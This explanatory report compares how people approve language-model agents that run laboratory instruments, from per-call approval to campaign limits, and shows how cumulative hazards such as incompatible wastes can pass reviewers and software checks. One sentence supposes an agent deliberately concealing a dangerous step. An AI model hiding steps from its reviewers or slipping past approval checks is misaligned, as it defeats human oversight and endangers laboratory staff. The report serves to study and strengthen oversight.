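# Approving the whole plan or each instrument call: human approval of AI agents in chemistry and biology laboratories

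## What does a person approve when a language model runs a laboratory?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots and instruments carry it out, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next one. Chemists call this cycle design, make, test, analyze. For years, the software in the design step was usually an optimization algorithm that searched among settings people had listed, and the laboratory's staff wrote the procedure around it. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models for this step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes two early systems, Coscientist and ChemCrow. Coscientist connected GPT-4 to literature search, code execution and laboratory automation. ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses inside a workflow that experts had designed.

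In this report, a language-model lab agent is a language model that writes experimental procedures and issues commands to laboratory equipment. Those commands can move robot arms, heat vessels and mix liquids, so laboratories usually want a person to approve something before the equipment starts. The person may be approving a page of English text, a file of robot code, a single movement of a pump, or a set of limits that will govern many experiments not yet designed.

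### From a sentence to an instrument call

PRISM, a system built mainly at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, turns a request in ordinary language into commands for laboratory machines (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026). The request might be to run a qPCR assay, which copies a stretch of DNA and measures the amount by fluorescence. One model searches the web for published procedures, and a second turns them into numbered English steps, each with a reagent, a volume, a source and a destination. A third checks the steps for missing information and inconsistent volumes, and a fourth makes the corrections. Another model then rewrites the steps as structured code, in which every entry names a robot, an action and the values the action needs. Control software sends these entries to the machines in order.

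The procedure has more steps in code than in English. "Seal the plate" is one step in English, but the robots have to fetch the plate, carry it to the sealing machine and run the seal. Some devices must also open before the arm can insert a plate and close before they can operate. The model works out this sequence itself, so a person who has read only the English has not seen the decisions it made.

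The last step is the instrument call, a single command from the agent to a device, such as dispensing, heating or injecting a sample. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a software layer through which agents operate laboratory hardware, requires each command to do one clearly defined thing. Engineers write and review the list of commands beforehand. The agent picks from the list and fills in the values, but it cannot rewrite the code that drives a device while an experiment is running. Before a command reaches the hardware, the software checks that it exists, has all its required inputs, and uses values of the right type and within the allowed range.

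A person can make the approval decision at any of these stages. The plan is the full procedure an agent proposes before a run. It may exist as prose, code or both, and a reviewer can read either version. In PRISM, the code first runs on a virtual copy of the laboratory, which detects collisions, missing plates and positions that an arm cannot reach. Each error goes back to the model, which revises the code until the virtual run finishes. A researcher reads the final protocol only after that, in part because a change made to suit the robots may have spoiled the experiment. If the researcher had approved only the English steps at the start, the robots would have executed a different document from the one approved.

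A person can also step in after the agent has started work. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the software that surrounds language models, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) distinguish approval before an action, review of the result afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent works alone until a risk signal such as an irreversible operation halts it. They treat the degree of autonomy as a setting that an operator can change by task and by tool. Review afterwards suits work on files, because a programmer can restore an earlier version, but it is a much weaker safeguard once an agent has mixed two liquids.

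### An 80-call oxidation screen

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to run a screen, a set of small parallel reactions, to compare several oxidants on one starting material. The agent writes a prose plan and then code that makes 80 instrument calls. Call 12 sends solvent rinse to waste bottle 2. Call 63 sends oxidant residue to the same bottle, where the two wastes can react dangerously. This step appears in the prose plan only as "discard residues", without a bottle number, and in call 63 only as "dispense to waste 2", without the bottle's current contents.

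The case is invented, but it could happen in a well-built system. Both calls are well-formed commands to a real destination, so checks on names, types and ranges like those in PUDA would let them through. A rehearsal in a virtual laboratory like PRISM's would probably do the same. Hsu and colleagues point out that their simulation includes no liquid physics, chemical reactions or biological processes, so it establishes only that the robots can perform the protocol.

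The agent has not disobeyed anyone either, since the chemist wanted a screen and is getting one. The danger comes from the combination of two commands 51 calls apart. This is a cumulative hazard, a danger that arises from several steps together and does not show in any one of them alone.

### How much one decision covers

Action-level approval is a separate human decision on each instrument call. Plan-level approval is one human decision on the whole plan before anything runs. The oxidation screen requires eighty decisions under action-level approval and one under plan-level approval. An action-level reviewer sees a single command with little context, while a plan-level reviewer sees a complete procedure, whose detail depends on whether the laboratory shows the prose, the code or both.

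A hold point combines plan-level and action-level approval, because it is a step in an approved plan that still needs its own human decision. The term comes from industrial inspection. In the pressure-vessel and piping codes collected in the *Hold Point* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, it means a point in a repair beyond which work may not continue until someone has made the required inspection. An industrial hold point therefore requires a physical inspection, not just a click to approve. Ren and colleagues suggest something similar for riskier laboratory actions: the agent drafts a protocol, explains the intended action and waits for a person before it sends commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. Read literally, that list covers most of what a laboratory robot does. A hold point at nearly every call would amount to action-level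 approval, so hold points save effort only if someone has chosen the few steps that need them.

Campaign approval covers more than a single plan, because a person approves a set of limits once and the agent may then choose many experiments within them. Software enforces these limits, which cover methods, materials, ranges and budget. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a working case from Toronto, where an agent chose which samples to run through a chemical analyzer. The researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of permitted samples. The agent then needed no separate approval for each injection, although the researcher could still withdraw its permission or stop it.

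Designs vary more outside the laboratory. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent products in use as of April 2026, most of them for programming, operating a computer or office work. Fifteen of the products pause to ask a person at run time, and most of those ask about single commands or calls. IsolateGPT, a research design, bundles related operations into one question. Devin, a programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Some command-line tools let the user give approval once for a whole session. Risk-adaptive designs estimate how dangerous an action is and interrupt the user only above a threshold.

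In practice, one of these kinds of approval can turn into another. Many products offer an "always allow" button beside yes and no, and one press turns an action-level approval into a standing permission. The button is meant to reduce approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with many approval requests. Wang and colleagues also found that the most frequent requests tend to show the least information. An everyday request displays only a one-line command, while the rarer kinds of approval come with summaries of plans and marked-up changes. Their counts are based on public documentation and are not direct evidence about laboratories, but "dispense to waste 2" is the same kind of one-line command.

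Applied to the oxidation screen, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | What one decision covers | Human decisions in one 80-call run |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level approval | One instrument call | 80 |
| Batch approval | A group of related calls | One for each group |
| Plan-level approval | The whole procedure | 1 |
| Plan-level approval with hold points | The procedure, except for the marked steps | 1, plus one for each hold point |
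| Session approval | Whatever the agent does until the session ends | 1, possibly before a plan exists |
| Risk-adaptive approval | An action that the software rates as risky | Anywhere from 0 to 80 |
| Campaign approval | Limits for many runs | None, if the run stays within the approved limits |

### Agents and optimizers

Laboratories have long given the freedom of campaign approval to another class of software, bounded optimizers. A bounded optimizer is an algorithm that picks the next experiment only from settings and ranges that people fixed in advance. In Bayesian optimization, the usual example, the algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far and proposes the settings that look most promising or most informative. It may choose oxidant four at a high loading, but it cannot add a rinse, change the order of steps or send residue to a different bottle, because none of those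 is among its settings. People wrote the surrounding procedure, and it stays the same from run to run.

A language-model lab agent can write steps that nobody listed in advance, and restricting it to a fixed list of commands still leaves it a lot of freedom. The screen in the Toronto study had six oxidant systems at four loadings, so a chemist could check all 24 reactions, excluding controls, one by one. But a procedure of 80 calls, each chosen from a menu of 30 reviewed device commands, has 30 to the power of 80 possible sequences, roughly a 1 followed by 118 zeros, even ignoring the values that go with each command. Most of these are nonsense that no agent would propose, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to inspect in advance. Engineers can therefore review every command on the menu without ever having considered a particular combination of calls that the agent later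 makes.

An optimizer can still be unsafe. The people who wrote its fixed procedure could have sent both wastes to bottle 2, and some combination inside the permitted ranges could be dangerous. But a reviewer can find such a mistake before the first run, and the correction holds for every later run, whereas an agent may route the waste in a new way each time.

The boundary also depends more on what the equipment will accept than on what kind of program controls it. In Liu and colleagues' system, a language model chose samples by weighing the objective, the earlier results and the remaining budget, without a hand-written rule. Yet it could submit only registered samples, by one approved method, at a fixed volume. Its choices at the instrument were about as narrow as an optimizer's, and people had prepared all the reactions. Ren and colleagues similarly let a script, a Bayesian optimizer or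 a language-model agent decide what to try next, using the same layer of device commands. Approving an agent's campaign is therefore like approving an optimizer's only to the extent that the approved limits also fix the steps. If the limits name the permitted oxidants and the budget but leave the waste to the agent, software that enforces them perfectly has no basis for blocking call 63.

### Safety, scientific value and responsibility

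People ask approval to do at least three jobs, and a signature that does one of them well may do nothing for the others.

Most obviously, a person approves the safety of a procedure, which should not injure anyone or damage the laboratory. Safety approval is much older than language models. The United States laboratory standard, reproduced in the National Research Council's *Appendix A* (2011), applies to all employers that use hazardous chemicals in laboratories. According to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety's *Implementing the OSHA Lab Standard* (2017), an employer's safety plan must state when a procedure or activity needs prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. Because the requirement covers procedures and activities, it is closer to plan-level than to action-level approval. It naturally applies to a human chemist, who keeps thinking about details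 such as the waste bottles after receiving approval.

The comparison with programming agents also weakens when it comes to safety. Wang and colleagues defend human approval mainly on the ground that only the user knows what the user intended, so no second model can settle whether an action fits the request. That is a good argument for human approval of file deletions, but it helps little with bottle 2. The chemist knows what the screen is for and cannot tell from that whether two wastes are compatible. To judge compatibility, the reviewer needs to know chemistry and what has gone into the bottle.

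A screen can be safe but scientifically worthless, for instance because it lacks a control, and a valuable screen can be dangerous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that instrument success and scientific validity need different evaluators. PRISM divides the work in roughly this way, with the simulation testing the robots' movements and a researcher judging the science. In Toronto, the automatic checks covered permissions, budgets and the state of the instrument, and Liu and colleagues state that these checks do not determine whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. A chemist who asks whether the oxidation plan compares the right oxidants is doing a proper scientific review, but may never consider where the residues go.

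The third job is to settle who is responsible for the decision. The American quality rule for nuclear plants, *10CFR50 appendixB*, lets an applicant delegate quality assurance to contractors, agents or consultants, but the applicant remains responsible. Those agents are people and firms, and the rule does not govern chemistry laboratories, but the principle carries over easily to a person who delegates a procedure to a language model. The Toronto system's records similarly attribute the agent's operations to both the agent and a signed-in researcher.

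Such a record identifies a person, but it is not evidence that the person examined anything or could have understood what there was to examine. For example, one chemist might sign a plan that says "discard residues", while another approves all 80 calls individually, including "dispense to waste 2". If the wastes react in bottle 2, either chemist would be equally easy to identify from the record.

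## Where do working laboratories put the approval?

Laboratories that have connected language models to real instruments ask people to approve very different things. One researcher approved a set of limits and later left the agent running an instrument for more than eight hours. Another researcher read the same plan twice, first as a scientific proposal and then as a file for the instrument to execute. Two other laboratories describe a workflow in which nobody approves individual experiments.

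### One approval and a switch in Toronto

Liu and colleagues connected their agent to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates the compounds in a sample and then measures their molecular masses. The samples came from 24 oxidation reactions and four controls, each in its own well on a plate. The agent was looking for the well with the most of a particular azo dye. Each measurement, or injection, used a fraction of a microliter from one well.

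The researcher described the campaign in a chat window, and the agent drafted the limits from the message. Software then checked the proposed method against what the instrument could run, so an invalid method would fail before anyone had to review it. Next, a panel showed the researcher the draft with two buttons, Approve and Deny.

A separate switch controlled whether the agent could act on its own. With the switch on, the agent could register a plate and submit single injections even without a campaign. Turning the switch off would take effect before the agent next changed anything in the laboratory.

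The agent had no direct connection to the instrument. Software on the laboratory server first checked each request against the emergency stop, the switch and the approved limits. A database service then confirmed that the sample existed. Finally, a program on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on its approved list, that no other session was using the instrument and that the queue had room. If a request failed any check, the agent received an error message with the reason.

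In the main campaign room the agent made 465 tool calls, which included reading files and analyzing spectra as well as requesting injections. The software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
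| The researcher had not yet switched on agent execution | 1 |

Only the last of these refusals stopped the agent from acting before a person had given permission. The agent then posted its request in the project's chat and waited for the researcher to turn on the switch. Most of the other refusals were routine coordination of instrument use. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign did not show whether those two checks would stop such a call. The 12 refusals out of 465 calls are not a catch rate (the share of hazardous proposals that a reviewer or a check stops), because nobody identified any hazardous proposals among the calls.

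All 12 refusals and all of the researcher's control actions came in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analyzing 16 results. Under action-level approval, a person would have had to return to approve each of the 13 submissions, or the instrument would have stood idle.

### What the Toronto approval missed

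The campaign approval covered less of the work than the design suggests. The agent had already submitted 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and these did not count toward the campaign's budget. They presumably ran under the switch, which allows single injections. If so, the researcher had permitted them, but through something closer to session approval than to campaign approval. When the campaign started, 12 of the 28 wells had already been through the instrument.

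The injection limit also changed after the approval. About 20 minutes into the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written to the campaign's database record, outside the approval step. The campaign used only 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

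Even so, the change exposed a weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The software checks each request against whatever limits are in the record, no matter who entered them. The agent had no permission to change its own limits, but a laboratory that relies on campaign approval also needs to control who else can edit the record and require a fresh approval after any edit.

Nobody tested the emergency stop or the ordinary Stop button, which cancels the agent's current turn, during the physical campaign. By design, the emergency stop blocks further submissions and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop, but an injection already under way finishes. That seems acceptable for a seven-minute measurement of a tiny sample, but a heater or a pump would need a stop that acts on the device itself.

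The lack of a check for chemical hazards mattered little here because people had finished most of the dangerous work before the approved campaign began. The agent had proposed the reactions, but experimental chemists reviewed the design, and people pipetted every reagent by hand. After the reactions, they quenched every well with thiosulfate, filtered the samples and loaded the plate into the instrument. In the imagined 80-call screen, the agent would handle the oxidants and their waste, so the Toronto campaign provides little evidence about whether a similar approval would be safe there.

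Liu and colleagues plan to extend the system to sample preparation, where the agent would choose the next reaction and an operator or approved automation would prepare it. They suggest that a separate chemical-safety agent could assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

The budget may also affect how the agent searches. In replays of the campaign's data, a simulator returned the stored measurement for whichever well the agent chose. When budgets were tight, the agent chose informative wells and typically reached the best one at about its seventh injection. Given a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until its 21st injection. The budget of 28 was tried only once, so the difference may be chance. If the pattern holds, approving a generous budget to avoid later amendments may also slow the search.

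### Two reviews before a destructive run

*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in charge of a time-of-flight secondary ion mass spectrometer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The instrument uses ion beams to knock material off a surface and identifies the charged fragments by mass, which destroys the material it measures. The samples were four tungsten oxide films, each about 45 nanometers thick, with a buried layer rich in the isotope oxygen-18. The agent had to determine the layer's depth, thickness and oxygen-18 content.

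The researcher first told the agent the scientific questions, the required data quality and what to do when a measurement fell short. The agent then wrote a plan. In the first review, the two revised the plan in conversation until the researcher agreed that the measurements suited the questions. The agent then converted it into a notebook of executable code containing the safety limits, the measurement settings and the order of the steps. In the second review, the researcher read the notebook, starting with the safety limits, and decided whether the instrument could safely run it. The researcher then launched the run by hand.

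This is plan-level approval in two parts, and it addresses two of the problems from the previous section. Reviewers consider the scientific question and the safety question separately, so they are less likely to skip one while absorbed in the other. Because the second review covers the code itself, the agent doesn't have to translate the approved document any further before running it.

However, the agent writes the safety limits. A careful reviewer may spot a limit that is too loose, but a missing limit is harder to notice.

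Planning, including both reviews, took 20 to 30 minutes. Ievlev developed the software and performed the experiments, so the reviewer was probably the person who knew the software best. A visiting scientist might take longer to read the same notebook or miss more in it.

### The agent's decisions at the checkpoints

After the launch, a state machine, a program that moves through defined steps, carried out the approved sequence. It paused after every measurement and waited for the agent to choose one of four responses:

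- Accept the measurement and continue.
- Correct a setting by a fixed formula, discard the measurement and repeat it at a spare location.
- Repeat the measurement once at a spare location with the same settings, if the problem looks temporary.
- Stop and wait for a person.

The agent makes the decision at these checkpoints, so a checkpoint becomes a hold point only when the agent chooses the fourth response.

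The second response mattered most for the data. The plan required 50 to 60 data points across each oxide layer. That number depends on how quickly the beam wears away the film, and the four films wore away at different speeds. After tuning the instrument on the first film, the agent got 48 points on the second, 66 on the third and 45 on the fourth. It made all three corrections with the formula, which multiplies the current setting by the measured value and divides by the target. With a target of 55, for example, a result of 66 points means multiplying the sputtering time by 1.2, so that the beam removes more material between readings. If the agent had kept the first setting, three of the four films would have missed the requirement.

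Destructive measurements need frequent checkpoints because the beam removes the material it measures, so each repeat uses up another spare location. After an ordinary scan, a researcher who discovers a bad setting the next morning can scan the same place again. An unattended queue of destructive measurements can finish without reporting errors and leave the researcher with unusable data and a spent sample. Pausing after every measurement limits the loss from a bad setting to one location.

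Pausing for approval would spoil some experiments. When an experiment follows atoms diffusing through a heated film, for example, the timing between measurements is part of the experiment, so Ievlev and colleagues would put the checkpoint after the whole series of measurements.

The run produced 35 measurements in 8.1 hours. The agent rejected five of them: the three that led to corrections and two affected by a fault in the ion source. When the source first failed, the agent treated the failure as temporary and repeated the measurement at a spare location. The second signal was about 30 percent too weak, so the agent stopped and called for help instead of using another location. An operator realigned the source, and the run resumed 13 minutes after the second bad measurement finished.

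People attended the instrument for about 40 minutes in total. The last 28 measurements took 6.7 hours and needed no operator at the instrument. The call for help therefore came early in the session, while the operator was already watching the first measurements. If the same fault had occurred at midnight, the instrument could have sat idle until morning. The remaining sample would have been safe, but the laboratory would have lost hours of instrument time.

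The agent also had less discretion than "autonomous run" implies. Ievlev and colleagues say conventional software could have made most of its choices. Twenty-one measurements met every criterion, and the three corrections followed the formula. The researcher had in effect approved most of the decisions in advance by approving the rules for making them. The agent's own judgment mattered in cases the rules did not cover, such as recognizing that the weak signal came from the ion source, not the film.

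After the run started, researchers could still ask the agent to add or remove measurements, change settings or overrule one of its decisions. These requests went through the same state machine and safety limits as the agent's own. The Toronto budget change had no comparable route.

The agent correctly ranked all four films by isotope content, although the team had hidden their compositions from it. This result supports the measurements and corrections the agent made in this session. It is weaker evidence about the safety limits, since Ievlev and colleagues report no attempt to push the agent past them.

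### Laboratories that check designs with software

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran far more experiments than either Toronto or Oak Ridge. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work. The language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Robots at Ginkgo's Boston laboratory prepared the mixtures on 384-well plates and measured the protein. Over six months they ran 480 plates designed by GPT-5, with 29,527 different mixtures.

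Validation software checked each of GPT-5's designs before it went to the robots. A design needed the right layout, the required controls and enough copies of each mixture, and could use only available reagents in permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. The method for choosing among the valid designs changed during the project. At first, a second language model, prompted to act as a senior scientist, criticized and ranked them. For the next 110 plates, the team chose at random. In the last round, it graded GPT-5's reasoning against a scoring guide written by human experts.

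Smith and colleagues do not describe a person approving any individual plate. During the two rounds of random selection, the validation software was the only check they describe before a design was run.

People made their decisions earlier, when they built the system around the model. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols, so GPT-5 could choose what went into a well but not how the robots put it there. The team also controlled the reagent list, buying and adding the reagents GPT-5 suggested if they were commercially available. This resembles campaign approval, with the software schema as the approved limits. However, Smith and colleagues do not describe a formal approval of the schema or say whether anyone reviewed the new reagents for hazards.

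After the runs, the team found two plates with fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 reduced the volume of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded the well's intended volume. The team added a rule to the software to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanoliters to microliters. Every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and none produced any protein.

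Two bad plates out of 480 is a low rate, but it includes only flaws that someone noticed afterwards, and these flaws wasted little more than the two plates. Both designs passed the automatic check. A human reviewer would probably have caught a plate containing only sugar, if they were still reading carefully after several hundred correct plates.

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its agents more freedom by letting them write the procedures as well as choose the ingredients. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, preprint, July 2025) describes how six language-model agents divide the work. One drafts a procedure, helped by a second that searches the literature. A reagent agent rules out procedures for which the laboratory lacks supplies. A programming agent writes the instrument code, checks it against the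 instruments' documentation and corrects errors. A fifth agent schedules and runs the code and reports the results, and a sixth suggests improvements.

According to the preprint, this whole workflow runs without human intervention, and its description includes no human approval before execution. The agents check their own work or each other's. In one test, the programming agent noticed that its code left out a reagent transfer. Without the correction, the robots would have heated and measured empty wells. In another, a heater was already in use, so the agent rewrote the procedure to use a different instrument. If a person had approved the first version of that code, the laboratory would have run a version that person had not approved.

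These checks deal with whether an experiment can run and whether it gives good results. Wu and colleagues do not describe a separate check for dangerous combinations of chemicals, even though AutoDNA's agents could change the chemistry in ways no one had listed beforehand. To improve a method for making DNA, the agents added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of an enzyme and a cobalt salt. Ginkgo's validation software would have rejected a reagent that people had not listed, whereas AutoDNA's agents decide which ingredients and conditions to explore, within what the laboratory has in stock.

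*Nature* published the work on November 4, 2026. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the system performed 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read it back without errors, while people restocked supplies and maintained the equipment. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, adds that software checks the programs, tracks the state of the instruments and allocates them among experiments. Neither report mentions a person who approves procedures or indicates that the system required one, though someone in the laboratory may well have read the procedures before the robots started.

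Nobody would want action-level approval here because approving 11,382 operations at ten seconds each would take a person almost 32 hours.

### Asking before every change

An agent for the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), laboratory-control software from the University of North Carolina, comes closest of these systems to action-level approval. The agent, described in *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026), has more than 40 tools. It runs read-only tools automatically but needs the user's explicit approval before it runs any tool that changes something.

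This rule is simple and easy to enforce, but one approval can cover very different amounts of work. The agent can ask to operate a single device function, submit a complete protocol, or submit an optimization campaign that will run many experiments. Each request changes the state of the laboratory, so each requires approval. If the whole submission counts as one operation, the user gives action-level approval in the first case, plan-level approval in the second and something like campaign approval in the third.

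EOS gives the user more to look at than a one-line command, showing the agent's protocol as a diagram of connected tasks that the user can edit directly. Software also checks that the devices exist, that the tasks fit together and that values lie within permitted ranges. It returns any errors to the agent, which revises the protocol and tries again.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent in simulated laboratories. In 65 attempts at four color-mixing tasks, its first protocol was correct 97 percent of the time. One incorrect protocol left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing colors. The agent normally revises a protocol until it passes the automatic checks, so this one had probably passed them. A user could have spotted the missing beaker in the diagram, but the test did not measure whether users noticed errors before approving a protocol.

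### Comparing the systems

Human approval in these laboratories does not increase with the agent's freedom. The Toronto agent could only choose samples for measurement, yet it needed a campaign approval and a switch. AutoDNA's agents could write procedures and change reagents, but the descriptions of that system mention no human approval. This may be partly because the laboratories had different worries. Ievlev and colleagues wanted to protect samples that they could not measure twice, while a failed mixture at Ginkgo used 20 microliters of material that the robots could prepare again.

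The people who built these systems ran all of the demonstrations, and none was meant to compare approval designs. The experiments, instruments and definitions of failure differ too much to show which arrangement is safer. For example, two flawed plates out of 480 at Ginkgo don't make its arrangement safer than the one at Oak Ridge, where the agent rejected five of 35 measurements. Those five rejections are evidence that the checkpoints worked. A fair comparison would run the same agent on the same experiments under different approval designs, and would include known hazards to see which design stopped them.

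| System | What a person approved | Human decisions | What software enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto LC-MS agent | Limits for one campaign and, separately, the agent's permission to act | One campaign approval and one switch, then a budget change outside the approval step | Switch, permitted wells, method, budget and access to the instrument |
| PACE-SIMS | The scientific plan, then the executable file and its safety limits | Two reviews and a manual launch, then one call for help during the run | Safety limits, order of steps and a pause until the agent chose a permitted response |
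| OpenAI and Ginkgo | No individual plates, as far as described; staff wrote the instrument protocols and controlled the reagent list | None described for each plate | Plate layout, controls, copies, reagents and volumes |
| AutoDNA | Nothing described | None described | Program checks, instrument status and scheduling; a language-model agent checked reagent supplies |
| EOS agent, in simulation | Each operation that changes something, from one device function to a whole campaign | One for each such operation | Approval before changes, valid devices and task order, permitted values |

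## What can a reviewer catch in a whole plan, and what stays hidden?

A reviewer can catch some mistakes only by seeing the whole procedure. The reviewer of a complete plan knows what the experiment is for, sees the steps in order, can add up how much of each material the robots will use, and can compare steps that are far apart. In the 80-call oxidation screen, for example, calls 12 and 63 both name waste bottle 2, so a chemist who reads the code to check where the waste goes can discover that solvent rinse and oxidant residue will end up in the same bottle.

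A complete plan also lets the reviewer notice a missing step. In Hsu and colleagues' tests of PRISM, the weakest model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote robot code for the qPCR assay that passed every check in the virtual laboratory but never removed the seal from the plate before the fluorescence reading. A researcher noticed the omission and told the model, which added the step. Someone approving the same commands one at a time would have seen only correct commands, with nothing to show that a step was missing between two of them.

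Refusing a plan before the robots start wastes no material. If a chemist instead stops the oxidation screen at call 63, the reactions have already run and the leftover oxidant still has to be disposed of.

### How a hazard gets lost in 80 calls

These benefits arise only if the danger appears in the written plan and the reviewer notices it. The shared waste bottle is one example of how a careful chemist could approve a dangerous plan, and small changes to the hypothetical screen produce several others.

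The plan might omit a setting. Suppose it calls for a pump to add oxidant but gives no speed, and the code doesn't set one either, so the pump runs at its default. If that default is fast and the reaction gives off heat, the vial could heat up faster than it can cool. The reviewer has no number to question in either the prose or the code.

Sometimes a model fills such a gap itself. Hsu and colleagues had several models write code for Cell Painting, an assay that stains parts of cells for imaging, and the models set "room temperature" to values from 22 to 25 °C. The instructions also called for storing a sealed plate at 4 °C indefinitely. GPT-5 changed this to 24 hours and left a note asking the researcher to adjust the time. Without the note, someone who had read only the English version would not have known about the change.

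Small volumes can add up to more than a container should hold. Suppose 20 of the 80 calls each send 15 mL of water wash to waste bottle 1, which holds 250 mL. Each call is well within the pump's range, but together they deliver 300 mL and the bottle overflows. Similarly, the ingredients on one of the flawed Ginkgo plates together exceeded the intended volume of the well.

Reusing a container is a different problem because the reviewer has to remember what is already inside. At call 63, that includes a rinse from 51 calls earlier. The bottle may also contain waste from last week's experiment, which the plan doesn't list.

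Order and waiting time matter as well. Suppose the plan adds thiosulfate to destroy leftover oxidant and then discards the mixture. If the agent reverses these steps, the list of materials and totals stays the same, but active oxidant goes into the waste. A wait can be even harder to spot because nobody writes it down. If the treated mixture slowly gives off gas, pressure builds in a capped vial while it waits for the analyzer. The plan lists "cap" and "analyze" on consecutive lines, and the reviewer can't know that the analyzer will be busy for three hours.

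Other details, such as the bottle number for the discarded residues, do not exist until the agent turns prose into code. According to *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, this translation is difficult because people write protocols for knowledgeable readers, while a machine needs that knowledge spelled out and kept consistent from step to step. When Hsu and colleagues asked six models to turn the English qPCR procedure into robot code, five omitted the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate. All six worked from the same English text, so a reviewer who approved that text would have approved the faulty code along with the correct code.

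A laboratory can address this by having the reviewer read the code, as the researcher at Oak Ridge did in the second of two reviews. It can also take the language model out of most of the translation, as in AutoLabs, an agent that prepares experiments for a liquid-handling robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoLabs* that the agent writes numbered steps in a strict format, the user picks hardware options such as the pipette tip, and ordinary software with fixed rules converts the result into the robot's file. Someone who reads the steps has therefore seen nearly everything the robot will do. Some gaps remain because a language model still looks up properties such as density and molecular weight during the conversion, after the user's last input.

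Longer plans are harder to review because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of calls. An 80-call plan contains 3,160 pairs of calls, and a 160-call plan contains 12,720, about four times as many. Most pairs don't interact, but the reviewer has to know which ones do.

All of these hazards can arise by accident, and an agent that deliberately concealed a dangerous step would be harder to catch.

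### An expert who missed the stirring

AutoLabs also provides the most direct evidence on how well a person finds mistakes in a chemistry plan. Panapitiya and colleagues chose five experiments, ranging from eight calibration samples to timed reactions across two plates, and wrote a correct procedure for each by hand. They ran each of 20 agent configurations ten times without human help. Whenever the agent asked a question, it received the same reply, to use its best judgment.

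F1, the measure used to score the steps, combines the share of the agent's steps that were correct with the share of the correct steps that it included. A perfect procedure scores 1, and the best configuration averaged about 0.87. F1 is useful for comparing agents but is a poor measure of danger. An agent that gets 79 of 80 steps right but sends one residue to the wrong bottle would still have an F1 of about 0.99.

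The team then had three data scientists or software engineers who knew little chemistry answer the agent's questions, and told them not to volunteer corrections. On the easy and moderately difficult experiments, the procedures were less accurate than with no human help. This suggests that unclear answers from non-experts can make a procedure worse, but it doesn't test non-experts as reviewers, because they were not supposed to fix anything.

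One systems engineer with deep experience of the robot reviewed AutoLabs' procedures, and most of them improved. The engineer noticed that AutoLabs had calculated volumes without using density and had failed to add a solid first. But the engineer did not notice that stirring commands were missing in the third experiment, that caps and stirring speeds were assigned to the wrong plates in the fourth, or that a stirring speed was set to zero in the fifth. Panapitiya and colleagues also list an unwanted delay in the fifth experiment among the oversights, although elsewhere they say the engineer found a delay in that experiment and had it removed.

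They suggest that such errors are easy to miss when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. Some could matter for safety. The fourth experiment heated mixtures containing methanol to 80 °C, above methanol's boiling point of about 65 °C, so a missing cap could let flammable vapor escape. The waste bottle in the oxidation screen is similarly peripheral to the chemistry, and a chemist absorbed in comparing oxidants could easily overlook it.

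One expert reviewing five procedures is far too small a sample to estimate a catch rate, and nobody planted hazards for the engineer to find. The expertise needed for a review may also be split between two people. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) explains that the engineer knows the instrument and the scientist knows the experiment, and that their knowledge doesn't necessarily overlap. The news release says AutoLabs translated every experiment successfully, but the trade magazine R&D World reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five.

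### Finding a mistake without being told what went wrong

Two biology tests give a rough idea of how hard it is to find an error in a written procedure. In ProtocolQA, part of FutureHouse's 2024 benchmark *LAB-Bench*, the reader gets a description of a failed experiment and chooses the remedy from a list. In BioLP-bench, the reader has to find the mistake in a protocol and correct it. Human experts scored 79 percent on ProtocolQA and 38 percent on BioLP-bench. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored about the same, with 81 and 36 percent.

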